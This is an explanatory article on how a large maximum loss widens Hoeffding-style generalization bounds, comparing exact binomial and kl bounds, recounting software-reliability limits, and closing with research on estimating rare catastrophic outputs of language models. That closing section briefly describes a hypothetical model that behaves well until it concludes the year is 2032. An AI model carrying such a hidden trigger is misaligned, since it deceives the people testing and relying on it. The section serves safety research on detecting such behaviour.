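# How the width of the loss range affects concentration-based generalization bounds

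## What a bound on expected loss asserts

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee about how a system will perform on new cases. To compute one, someone runs the system on a sample of cases, scores how bad each outcome is, averages the scores and adds a margin for sampling error. The sum is an upper limit on the system's long-run average score. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when performance on observed data carries over to new data. They rely on concentration inequalities, theorems that limit how far a sample average strays from its expected value. The best-known of these theorems take the worst possible score as an input, and the margin grows in proportion to it. If one rare outcome is extremely bad, the margin can be so large that the sample average barely affects the bound.

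### Loss, risk and the sample

The loss of an outcome is a number, never negative here, that is higher the worse the outcome. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. In practice, some errors are usually worse than others. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the example of a fire alarm. A needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 Danish kroner, a missed fire costs the house, worth 3,000,000 kroner, and a correct prediction costs nothing. If the same alarm were in a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the loss for a missed fire would rise to that amount.

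The loss range, B, is the largest possible loss minus the smallest. It is 3,000,000 kroner for the cheaper house and 10,000,000 kroner for the more expensive one. B depends on which losses are possible, so a year without fires doesn't reduce it.

The risk is the expected loss on a new case from the same distribution as the sample. Nobody can observe it directly, because the distribution is unknown. What a tester can observe is the average loss over n sampled cases. For a system that the tester chose without looking at the sample, this average is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples it would centre on the risk. Any one sample may still flatter the system, and an upper bound allows for that:

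risk ≤ average loss in the sample + width, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound's width is its distance above the sample average. The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that an unrepresentative sample makes the bound false.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none influences another. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls this the only assumption in the setting that nobody can verify. He gives the example of rain forecasting, where the assumption is not quite true but seems reasonable for days that are far apart. New cases must also resemble the old ones, and Seldin warns that a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do far worse on Twitter. Neither δ nor the width allows for a failure of these assumptions,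 so a tester who doubts them has to account for that separately.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers

The risk of a given system is a fixed number, while the sample varies. In *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet (2003) explains that the target is fixed first, then someone picks a sample, and the bound holds for most samples. Seldin recommends rearranging the inequality to make this clear. In the rearranged form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average does not fall below the risk by more than the width. Textbooks usually print the other form, which makes the risk look like the random quantity.

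Langford takes a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ = 0.1, an exact calculation puts the true error rate between 0.30 and 0.47. Langford also remarks that the true rate might be 0.5. The interval would then be wrong. A forecaster with that error rate would make 38 or fewer errors in only about 1% of 100-day samples, but we could not tell from the data that we had drawn such an unlucky sample.

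When δ is 0.05, the 95 per cent describes the procedure before the data arrive, not the chance that a particular computed bound is true. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two measurements of an unknown mean and reports the entire number line if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This captures the mean half the time, so it is a valid 50 per cent procedure, but anyone who sees the result knows whether it succeeded. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that the stated probability applies to a particular interval. A milder case occurs with bounds on risk, where a bound above the largest possible loss is certainly true, whatever δ was.

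The misreading is common among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95 per cent confidence interval. About 2 per cent recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Critics have faulted the questionnaire's methodology, but studies using other questions also found high error rates.

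A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ fails, on average, in at most a δ share of repeated uses. An inspector who certifies twenty systems a year at δ = 0.05, with fresh data each time, should expect at most one false bound a year on average. For zero-one loss, Langford shows that the exact bound fails on essentially a δ share of samples whenever the true error is large enough, so the actual failure rate is then close to this limit.

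Because risk is an average, a bound on it also does not limit the loss on any single case. The expected loss can be below 1 even if the next case has a loss of a million, provided such cases are rare enough.

### A fixed system and a learned one

Everything above assumes that the system was chosen before anyone looked at the sample. The system may still have been trained on other data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the usual bound for held-out data by treating a trained neural network as a fixed function. The network's weights depend heavily on the training data, but the held-out cases are independent of those data, so the losses on them are independent draws. The formula does not depend on the number of weights. Langford describes this as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples.

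Bounding a predictor's risk with the same data that produced it is a different problem. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

The resulting bias can be severe. In another of Seldin's examples, a school has 2n students, and an algorithm must predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The algorithm may use any rule, and it sees n randomly sampled students. Some rule fits all of them perfectly, so the average loss in the sample is zero. But the sample covers at most half the school, and the rule can only guess for the other students, with an expected loss of ½, so the risk is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. A valid bound for a rule chosen this way has to hold for every predictor in the hypothesis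 class, the set from which the algorithm chooses, so it must be wider.

Which of the two jobs a tester faces depends on how people have used the data, not on what the file is called. Seldin describes a developer who scores one method on a test set, is unhappy with the result, trains a neural network, and adopts it because its test score is better. Because the developer used the test set to choose the network, the network's score on it is biased. The same happens when a developer runs ten thousand tests, fixes whatever failed, and reports the repaired system's score on the same tests. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that true test sets are rare, since someone else has usually evaluated a classifier on the data already.

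Fresh test data give the simpler and usually much tighter bound, but a case kept for testing cannot be used for training. Langford notes that for some combinations of problem and algorithm, adding the held-out examples to the training set would cut the true error from one half to zero. Holding out data harms training most when data are scarce. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, point out that splitting a very small dataset makes the model noticeably worse and still leaves too few cases to assess it reliably.

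### Two senses of "vacuous"

A bound is vacuous in the strict sense if it is no lower than the largest possible loss. Such a bound is true but uninformative. Kim and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that an error rate is below 200 per cent, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise defines a vacuous bound as a trivial upper limit, such as an error above 100 per cent. A bound is vacuous in the practical sense if it is too high to inform the decision at hand, so the same bound can be vacuous for one decision but not for another.

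A bound can be non-vacuous in the strict sense and still be of little use. When a classifier has to choose between two answers, a coin toss already achieves an error rate of about one half, so a bound of 0.7 leaves open that the classifier is worse than a coin toss. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports bounds for Llama-2 language models fine-tuned with small add-on components, on a scale where 1 is the vacuous value. The bounds for three model sizes run from 0.918 down to 0.822, and with a larger add-on the bound rises to 1.071. The paper proposes that an adaptation with a bound below 1 is "certified safe". A bound below 1 is not enough to justify that label, because even a bound of 0.822 excludes only the worst 18 per cent of the scale, and whether the remaining 82 per cent is safe depends on the application.

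*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that are only non-vacuous from those that are also tight, meaning close to the risk itself. For models that screen content for safety, it obtains non-vacuous guarantees from as few as 792 samples.

Bousquet judges a bound by its intended use. In 2003 his personal opinion was that taking the number itself seriously was hopeless, because most theoretical bounds on classification error were far above 1. That opinion now looks too pessimistic, at least about getting bounds below the largest possible loss. Kim and colleagues report such bounds, called non-vacuous, from as few as 100 examples for some models with seven billion parameters, by learning only a handful of weights that blend existing models. Bousquet's point about intended use still holds, and it matters more as the largest possible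 loss, B, grows. If B is 1,000,000, bounds of 900,000 and 500 are both non-vacuous in this strict sense, but neither helps someone who needs to know whether the expected loss is below 2.

### What a huge maximum cost takes away

A large B is not a problem by itself. Converting losses from kroner to øre multiplies every loss by 100, so the average, the risk and B are all multiplied by 100. In Hoeffding's inequality, the standard theorem for losses with a known range, the width is B times a factor that depends only on n and δ, so it is also multiplied by 100. The average, the risk and the width stay the same relative to B, and the conversion should not change any decision.

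Increasing B makes a bound less informative when the ordinary losses stay the same. Suppose two fire alarms never miss a fire, but one raises a false alarm on 1 night in 100 and the other on 10 nights in 100, so their expected losses are 20 and 200 kroner a night. A householder would care about that 180-kroner difference, but it is only 0.006 per cent of the range in the cheaper house and less than 0.002 per cent in the more expensive one. A method that estimates the expected loss to within one per cent of the range cannot distinguish the two alarms in either house, because the ordinary losses, where the observed differences between systems lie, occupy only a tiny part of the range.

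Hoeffding's interval has the same length for every predictor, however much its losses vary. In *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, Maurer and Pontil (2009) call the result a "uniformly blurred view" of the predictors.

### The running example

One set of numbers is enough to compare the available methods. The numbers are illustrative, and no real system supplied them.

| Quantity | Value |
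|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | between 0 and 1 |
| Loss in a catastrophe, and hence the loss range B | 1,000,000 |
| Independent tests, n | 10,000 |
| Catastrophes seen | none |
| Average loss in the sample | 0.1 |
| Confidence parameter, δ | 0.05 |
| Goal | certify the expected loss to within 1 unit |

The developers finished the system before the tests began and have not changed it since. Certifying its expected loss to within 1 unit requires a width of at most 1, so the bound can be no higher than 1.1. This is a precision of one millionth of B.

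Write p for the catastrophe rate, the probability that one case produces the catastrophic loss, and m for the mean of the ordinary losses. Then

risk = (1 − p) × m + p × 1,000,000.

The ordinary part of the expected loss is at most 1, so if catastrophes were impossible, the goal would be met without any testing. The difficulty comes entirely from the catastrophic part, p × 1,000,000, where p is the probability of a catastrophe. This part equals 1 when p is one in a million.

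The sample average is a poor guide to that product. With no catastrophe among the 10,000 tests, the average cannot exceed 1, and a single catastrophe would have raised it from 0.1 to about 100. No sample of this size can therefore have an average between 1 and 100. But if m is 0.1 and p is one in a million, the risk is about 1.1, which lies in that gap.

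## Computing the Hoeffding bound when one outcome is very costly

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved the inequality that bears his name in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963). Suppose that n losses are independent, that each lies in an interval of length B, and that each has the same expected value, the risk. Then for any ε > 0,

P(sample average ≤ risk − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/B²).

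Here P is the probability of the event in brackets, and exp(x) is e to the power x. The event is that the sample makes the system look better than it is by at least ε. The same limit applies to the probability that the sample makes the system look worse than it is by at least ε. A tester who wants to guard against both errors adds the two probabilities, but an upper bound on the risk only requires guarding against the first.

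Seldin asks how likely ten tosses of a fair coin are to give eight or more heads. Each toss has a range of 1, and the average has to exceed its expected value by at least 0.3, so Hoeffding's bound is exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. The exact probability is about 0.05, roughly a third of the bound.

### The proof in three steps

The proof starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity Y is never negative, then P(Y ≥ t) is at most the expected value of Y divided by t. For example, a quantity that averages 2 can reach 20 at most a tenth of the time. As Seldin points out, applying this directly to a sample average gives a limit that doesn't shrink as n grows, so the proof applies it to an exponential. Let Dᵢ be the risk minus the i-th loss, which has an expected value of zero. The sample average is too low by at least ε exactly when D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ nε. For any positive number λ, this is the same event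 as exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ≥ exp(λnε), and Markov's inequality gives

P ≤ E[exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] / exp(λnε),

where E is the expected value. Because the losses are independent, the numerator is the product of the n separate terms E[exp(λDᵢ)]. Without independence this step fails, and so can the conclusion. If all 10,000 tests are copies of one randomly drawn case, their average is just the loss on that case, however many copies there are.

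The next step is Hoeffding's lemma, and it is where the range enters. If D has mean zero and lies in an interval of length B, then

E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²B²/8).

To see why, note that an exponential curve bends upwards, so between the two ends of the interval it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Replacing the curve with the line can only raise the expected value. The expected value of a straight line depends only on the mean of D, so the result is the same as if D took just two values, the ends of the interval. Write q for the probability of the upper end and u for λB. The logarithm of the expected value is then

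φ(u) = −qu + ln(1 − q + qeᵘ).

At u = 0, both φ and its slope are zero. The second derivative of φ is r(1 − r), where r = qeᵘ/(1 − q + qeᵘ) is between 0 and 1. Since r(1 − r) is at most ¼, Taylor's theorem implies that φ(u) is at most ½ × ¼ × u², which equals λ²B²/8.

Multiplying the n terms together gives P ≤ exp(nλ²B²/8 − λnε). This holds for every positive λ, so we choose the one that minimizes the exponent, λ = 4ε/B². The exponent is then 2nε²/B² − 4nε²/B² = −2nε²/B², which gives the Hoeffding bound P ≤ exp(−2nε²/B²).

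The factor ¼ comes from the worst-case distribution. The product r(1 − r) reaches ¼ only at r = ½, when the loss equals its minimum half the time and its maximum half the time. Its standard deviation is then B/2, the largest possible for its range. In the running example, such a system would cause a catastrophe in half of its tests. A system with a catastrophe rate of one in a million has a standard deviation of about 1,000 instead of 500,000, yet the formula gives both systems the same width.

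Ten thousand tests without a catastrophe practically rule out the even split, which would produce such a sample with probability 2^(−10,000). Hoeffding's width doesn't use this information. The zero-failure bound uses the count of catastrophes, and variance-sensitive bounds use the observed spread of the losses.

### Solving for the width and the sample size

Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ and solving for ε gives the width. Solving for n instead gives the number of tests that a chosen width ε requires:

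width = B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

n = B² × ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The width grows in proportion to B, and the required sample size grows in proportion to B². The square of the range also appears in sample-size formulas for bandit problems, in which a learner tries several options to find the best one.

In the running example δ is 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 2.996. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.01224, and multiplying by 1,000,000 gives a width of about 12,240. To get the width of 1 they wanted, the developers would need about 1.5 trillion tests, which would take 47 years at a thousand tests a second.

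| Loss range B | Width at n = 10,000 | Upper bound when the average is 0.1 | Tests for a width of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0122 | 0.112 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.32 | about 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 122 | about 150 million |
| 1,000,000 | 12,239 | 12,239 | about 1.5 trillion |

The table uses δ = 0.05. The 2 tests in its first row are unnecessary because the risk there cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 tests, the formula gives a width of 1 or less for ranges up to about 82.

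In the last row, the sample average contributes only 0.1 to a bound of 12,239, so halving the system's ordinary losses would barely change the bound. The bound is too loose to inform the developers' decision, although it is non-vacuous in the strict sense. Two tests would be enough to make it non-vacuous in that sense, with a width of 0.87 × B.

Changing δ does little to narrow the bound, because δ enters through a logarithm. Moving from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the width only 52 per cent larger, and accepting less confidence narrows it very little. According to Seldin, any two of n, ε and δ determine the third. With 10,000 tests and a width of 1, δ would have to be about 0.99999998, and the guarantee would then hold with a probability of at least 2 in 100 million.

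The fire alarm in the cheaper house has the same problem. With B at 3,000,000 kroner, 10,000 nights of records give a width of about 36,700 kroner a night, while the two alarms differ by 180 kroner. Reducing the width to 180 kroner would take more than a million years of nightly records.

Even a sharper version of the inequality would give far too large a width in this example. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that the 1963 results stood unimproved until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of them. Such refinements are limited because any formula that assigns one width to every distribution with this range has to cover a loss evenly split between 0 and 1,000,000. For that loss, the average of 10,000 cases falls short of the risk by more than about 8,220 in 5 per cent of samples, so the width cannot go below about 8,220. That is two thirds of Hoeffding's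 width and still thousands of times too large.

On real data, Hoeffding's intervals are also much wider than the usual ones. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared methods on the scores of 19 models in 12 tasks of outlining organs, tumours or blood vessels in scans. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's intervals were typically more than three times as wide as intervals based on Student's t distribution or on resampling the data. Where the scores varied little, Hoeffding's intervals were about seven times as wide.

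The narrower intervals still aren't a good choice for rare catastrophes, because they estimate the spread of the losses from the sample, and a sample without a catastrophe shows almost none of the true spread. If the catastrophe rate in the running example is one in a million, 99 per cent of samples contain no catastrophe, and a t interval computed from any of those samples would lie far below the true risk.

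### Where B comes from

The inequality holds for any interval that is certain to contain every possible loss, so underestimating B removes the guarantee. Overestimating B keeps the guarantee, but a value ten times too high makes the width ten times larger and the required sample a hundred times larger.

Some scores, such as an error indicator, have a maximum by definition. Others have one because the task's designers set it. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, test simulated running and walking robots that earn at most 1 point per step over 1,000 steps, so the total lies between 0 and 1,000. Higher scores are better, so a tester needs a lower bound, which is the average score minus the Hoeffding width. A thousand runs would give a width of about 68 points at the failure probability of 0.0001 that they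 allow for each task. Schnitzer and colleagues note that Hoeffding's formula can be conservative because it has to hold for a worst-case distribution, and they use a variance-sensitive bound for these robots instead.

When the loss is money, the maximum usually comes from a price or a contract, such as the value of the house or a cap on liability. A liability cap limits what one party pays, so if the harm to other people can exceed the cap, a bound with B set to the cap does not apply to their expected loss.

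A tester can also create a maximum by counting every loss above some level as that level. With a cap of 100, the running example has a width of 1.22, but the bound now applies to the expected capped loss. If the catastrophe rate is one in a million, the part of the risk above the cap is 0.9999, almost the entire unit the developers were trying to control. Capping is legitimate if the tester fixes the cap in advance and states that the bound covers only the capped loss.

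MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a general form in which each case has its own interval, and the sum of the squared interval lengths replaces n × B². Suppose the developers know before testing that only 100 of their 10,000 cases could end in a catastrophe, and that the loss on the others cannot exceed 1. The width then falls from 12,240 to about 1,224. This bounds the risk in deployment only if the limit of 1 on the harmless cases is certain and dangerous cases are as common in deployment as in the test set.

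### Why the largest observed loss cannot serve as B

If B is unknown, using the largest loss in the sample in its place can make the bound invalid. In the running example that loss is at most 1, so the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.112, well below the goal of 1.1. But if ordinary losses average 0.1 and the catastrophe rate is one in a million, the risk is about 1.1. About 99 per cent of samples contain no catastrophe, and in nearly all of these the computed bound is close to 0.11 and false. The procedure therefore fails about 99 per cent of the time, although its stated failure rate is 5 per cent.

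The proof does not hold if B is computed from the sample. Hoeffding's lemma requires an interval that contains every possible loss, including those that did not occur in the sample. The Markov step also requires a λ that does not depend on the sample. Seldin stresses that the best λ meets this condition, but because λ = 4ε/B², it does so only if B is a fixed number.

More sophisticated statistical methods cannot recover B from the data either. In *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions*, Hoeffding (1956) takes a distribution with a positive mean and adds one distant negative value, with a tiny probability, that brings the mean to zero. The smaller the probability, the further away the value must lie and the less likely it is to appear in a sample. Hoeffding proves that no test with a finite expected number of observations can distinguish positive means from zero means better than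 guessing, even if the tester can decide after each observation whether to continue.

Losses pose the same problem with the sign reversed. An outcome with a probability of one in a million and a loss of one billion would add 1,000 to the risk, and 10,000 tests would be just as likely to miss it if the loss were one million. The maximum loss therefore has to come from knowledge of the system and what it can affect.

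### Checking the B in a published bound

A reader can recover the maximum loss B used in a published bound by dividing the bound's width by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the divisor is 0.01224, or 0.01358 if the interval is two-sided, because ln(2/δ) then replaces ln(1/δ). A width of 0.0120 in a one-sided bound therefore implies a B of 0.98. If 0.98 is also the largest loss in the results, the analyst probably took B from the sample. A maximum set in advance is more likely to be a round number or the price of something, and the analyst should state its source.

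Rescaling can hide the same mistake. An analyst may divide every loss by the largest one observed, which gives scores between 0 and 1, and then apply the formula with B = 1. Converting the result back to the original units multiplies the width by the observed maximum, so the answer is the same as using that maximum as B. Discarding the largest losses as outliers before the calculation also understates B and lowers the sample average.

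The general formula in the supplement to André and colleagues' paper has the range under the square root without squaring it. This doesn't affect their results, because they apply it to scores between 0 and 1. With B = 1,000,000, however, it would give a two-sided width of 13.6 instead of 13,581. It also handles changes of units incorrectly. Converting kroner to øre should multiply the width by 100, but the faulty formula multiplies it by only 10.

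## Bounding a failure rate close to zero

The width of a Hoeffding interval does not depend on how many catastrophes the tests produced. A tester can use that count by treating catastrophe as a yes-or-no event. The number of catastrophes in n independent tests then follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is the catastrophe rate p. A computer can calculate its probabilities exactly for any given p, so the tester does not need a worst-case inequality.

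### The exact bound from a count

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Learning theorists often call it binomial tail inversion, and it is the exact calculation that Langford applied to the rain forecaster. It finds the highest rate that is still compatible with a count as low as the one observed. With k catastrophes in n tests, the steps are:

1. Pick a candidate rate p and add up the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, …, k catastrophes in n tests.
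2. If the total is above δ, try a higher p. If it is below δ, try a lower one.
3. Stop when the total equals δ. That value of p is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

The search works because the total falls steadily as p rises. Statistical software makes the search unnecessary, since the answer is also the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

With no catastrophes, the total has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives the zero-failure bound, p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 0.0002995 for 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05. With one catastrophe the bound is 0.000474. At that rate, the probability of no catastrophe is about 0.9 per cent and the probability of exactly one is about 4.1 per cent, which add up to 5 per cent. With three catastrophes the bound is 0.000775.

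To see why the method is valid, fix the true rate p. The bound falls below p only if the probability, under p, of a count as low as the observed one or lower is less than δ. Let c be the largest such count. The bound fails exactly when the observed count is c or less, which happens with probability less than δ.

Many packages report a two-sided interval, which allows δ/2 for each side. After 10,000 tests without a failure, its upper end is 0.000369, compared with 0.0002995 for the one-sided bound. The tester has to fix n in advance for either bound. Someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good enough gives a bad system several chances to pass, so the probability of a false bound can exceed δ.

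For small p, the zero-failure bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, so after n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". It always slightly overestimates the exact bound. For 10 tests it gives 0.30, where the exact bound is 0.26, and for 10,000 tests the two differ by less than 0.2 per cent. For δ = 0.01 the 3 becomes 4.6, and for δ = 0.001 it becomes 6.9.

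In the running example, the ordinary part of the risk is at most 1, so a catastrophe rate of at most 0.0002995 limits the risk to about 300.5. Hoeffding's bound from the same 10,000 tests was 12,239.

Certifying a catastrophe rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a catastrophe, but a system needs to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. A system with a rate of one in two million meets the target but has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. For a 95 per cent chance, its rate would have to be about one in 58 million.

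### The kl bound and why it beats Hoeffding near zero

Clopper–Pearson requires yes-or-no outcomes. Gaffke's method generalizes it to other losses with a known range, and the kl form of the Chernoff bound is a simpler alternative. For two probabilities q and p, define

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where 0 × ln 0 counts as 0. The value is zero when q and p are equal and grows as they move apart. If n independent losses lie between 0 and 1 and have expected value p, then for any q below p,

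P(sample average ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n × kl(q‖p)).

The proof of the kl bound follows that of Hoeffding's inequality but omits one approximation. The last step of Hoeffding's lemma replaced φ(u) with the simpler upper bound u²/8. Keeping φ(u) and choosing the best u gives the kl bound. Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains both this sharper bound and the familiar one.

To get an upper bound on the risk, the tester sets q to the sample average and finds the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. Above q, kl(q‖p) rises with p, so the tester can find this p by repeatedly halving the interval from q to 1. Thirty halvings locate it to within one billionth. When q is zero, kl(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), and the result is exactly the zero-failure bound. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to learned predictors, use the same inversion.

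| Catastrophes in 10,000 tests | Clopper–Pearson bound on p | kl bound on p | Hoeffding bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000300 | 0.000300 | 0.0122 |
| 1 | 0.000474 | 0.000574 | 0.0123 |
| 3 | 0.000775 | 0.000943 | 0.0125 |

The kl bound also applies directly to the losses in the running example, once the tester divides them by B. The average becomes 0.0000001, and solving for p gives 0.00030043. Multiplying by 1,000,000 gives an upper bound of 300.4 on the risk from catastrophes and ordinary losses combined.

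Pinsker's inequality explains the difference from Hoeffding. For any q and p,

kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

Pinsker's inequality gives kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². If kl(q‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, then 2(p − q)² is also at most ln(1/δ)/n, and solving for p gives Hoeffding's bound. The kl bound is therefore never higher than Hoeffding's. How much lower it is depends on how far kl(q‖p) exceeds 2(p − q)². As a function of q, kl has a second derivative of 1/(q(1 − q)), and Pinsker's inequality replaces this with its minimum, 4, which occurs at q = ½. At q = 0.0003 the second derivative is about 3,300, more than 800 times the minimum.

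Seldin treats Pinsker's inequality and a refined version of it as relaxations of the kl bound. The refined version, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q below p, leads to a formula that needs no search:

p ≤ q + √(2q × ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

When q is zero, the square-root term is zero and the width shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. For 10,000 tests with no failures, the formula gives 0.0006, which is twice the exact bound but a twentieth of Hoeffding's.

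### What no method can avoid

A method that sees only the sampled losses cannot get much below 300 in the running example. Suppose that a method computes an upper bound from n losses, and that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of losses between 0 and B. If all n losses are zero, the bound must then be at least

B(1 − δ^(1/n)).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the method returns a number U smaller than B(1 − δ^(1/n)) when all n losses are zero. Then some probability p lies between U/B and 1 − δ^(1/n). Consider a system whose loss is B with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its risk is pB, which is larger than U. The probability that all n of its losses are zero is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is larger than δ because p is smaller than 1 − δ^(1/n). In every such sample the method returns U, which is below the true risk, so the method fails with probability greater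 than δ.

The argument applies to any formula that returns the same answer for the same losses. In the running example, the minimum is 299.5. If every ordinary loss were exactly 0.1, the same proof with 0.1 in place of 0 would give 299.6, less than one unit below the kl bound of 300.4. A more sophisticated analysis of the same 10,000 losses can therefore barely improve on the kl bound unless it adds an assumption about the distribution.

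By this result, a tester who sees only zeros needs about B × ln(1/δ)/ε tests to bring the bound on the mean down to ε, whereas the number in Hoeffding's formula grows with B². For B = 1,000,000 and ε = 1, that is 3 million tests, which take 50 minutes at a thousand tests a second, instead of 1.5 trillion. With black-box sampling alone, the number of tests must still grow in proportion to B.

Reaching the developers' actual goal, a bound of 1.1 with an average loss of 0.1, takes about 3.9 million tests with the kl bound. Bounding the catastrophe rate separately reduces this to a little over 3 million, but the tests must still produce no catastrophes.

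### Earlier results on very reliable software

Reliability engineers reached the same limit in the 1990s, when aircraft makers were moving flight control to software. A common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is one per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000.

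In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low in any practical amount of time. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote selects the output. If two versions fail independently, each on one input in 100,000, both fail on only one in 10 billion. But this calculation assumes independence, and checking that assumption requires measuring how often the versions fail together, a rate too low to measure in practice.

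Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini addressed the question with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An assessor who initially regards all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, should give it only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another t hours. Drawing a stronger conclusion from the same test requires stronger prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, could justify beliefs strong enough to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

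The running example is much less demanding, because running 3 million tests on a piece of software may be feasible. The same obstacle arises if an expert must judge the outcome of each test, or if B is a thousand times larger.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

The minimum of B(1 − δ^(1/n)) applies to methods that use only losses. A neural network's weights provide more information, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has tried to use. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically even when nobody can find an input that makes it do so. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester may be unable to write documents convincing enough to trigger the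 change, but the condition is somewhere in the model's weights.

ARC tested the idea on a much simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), using small language models with one, two or four layers. Each model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Wu and Hilton chose one token at random, and used the event that this token received the highest score as a stand-in for a catastrophe. The inputs were random sequences of tokens, each drawn independently of the others.

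The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found these probabilities by brute force, running the model on about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method had a computing budget equal to roughly 100,000 runs of the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs from a distribution that made the target token more likely, and corrected for this by weighting each input by its original probability divided by its new one. One method raised the probability of individual input tokens that favoured the target. The other moved from one input to the next by replacing tokens in ways that made the target more likely.

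The best method based on the model's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations for each one, the list of numbers the last layer produces just before the scores. It splits each list into two parts, one along a direction linked to the target token and one containing everything else. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. 100,000 inputs would give 10 billion combinations, but a sorting trick avoids checking them one at a time. A simpler method fitted a normal distribution to the activations.

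Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the normal distribution did about as badly as a constant guess. Using the model's internals helped, but searching for suitable inputs helped more. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, calls this a negative result for ARC's approach.

A follow-up on the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), makes the ranking less clear. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. The follow-up compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros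 but systematically overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. For a safety test, an estimate of zero is the worst kind of error. The reference values are also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token is expected to appear only about four times in 4 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48 per cent.

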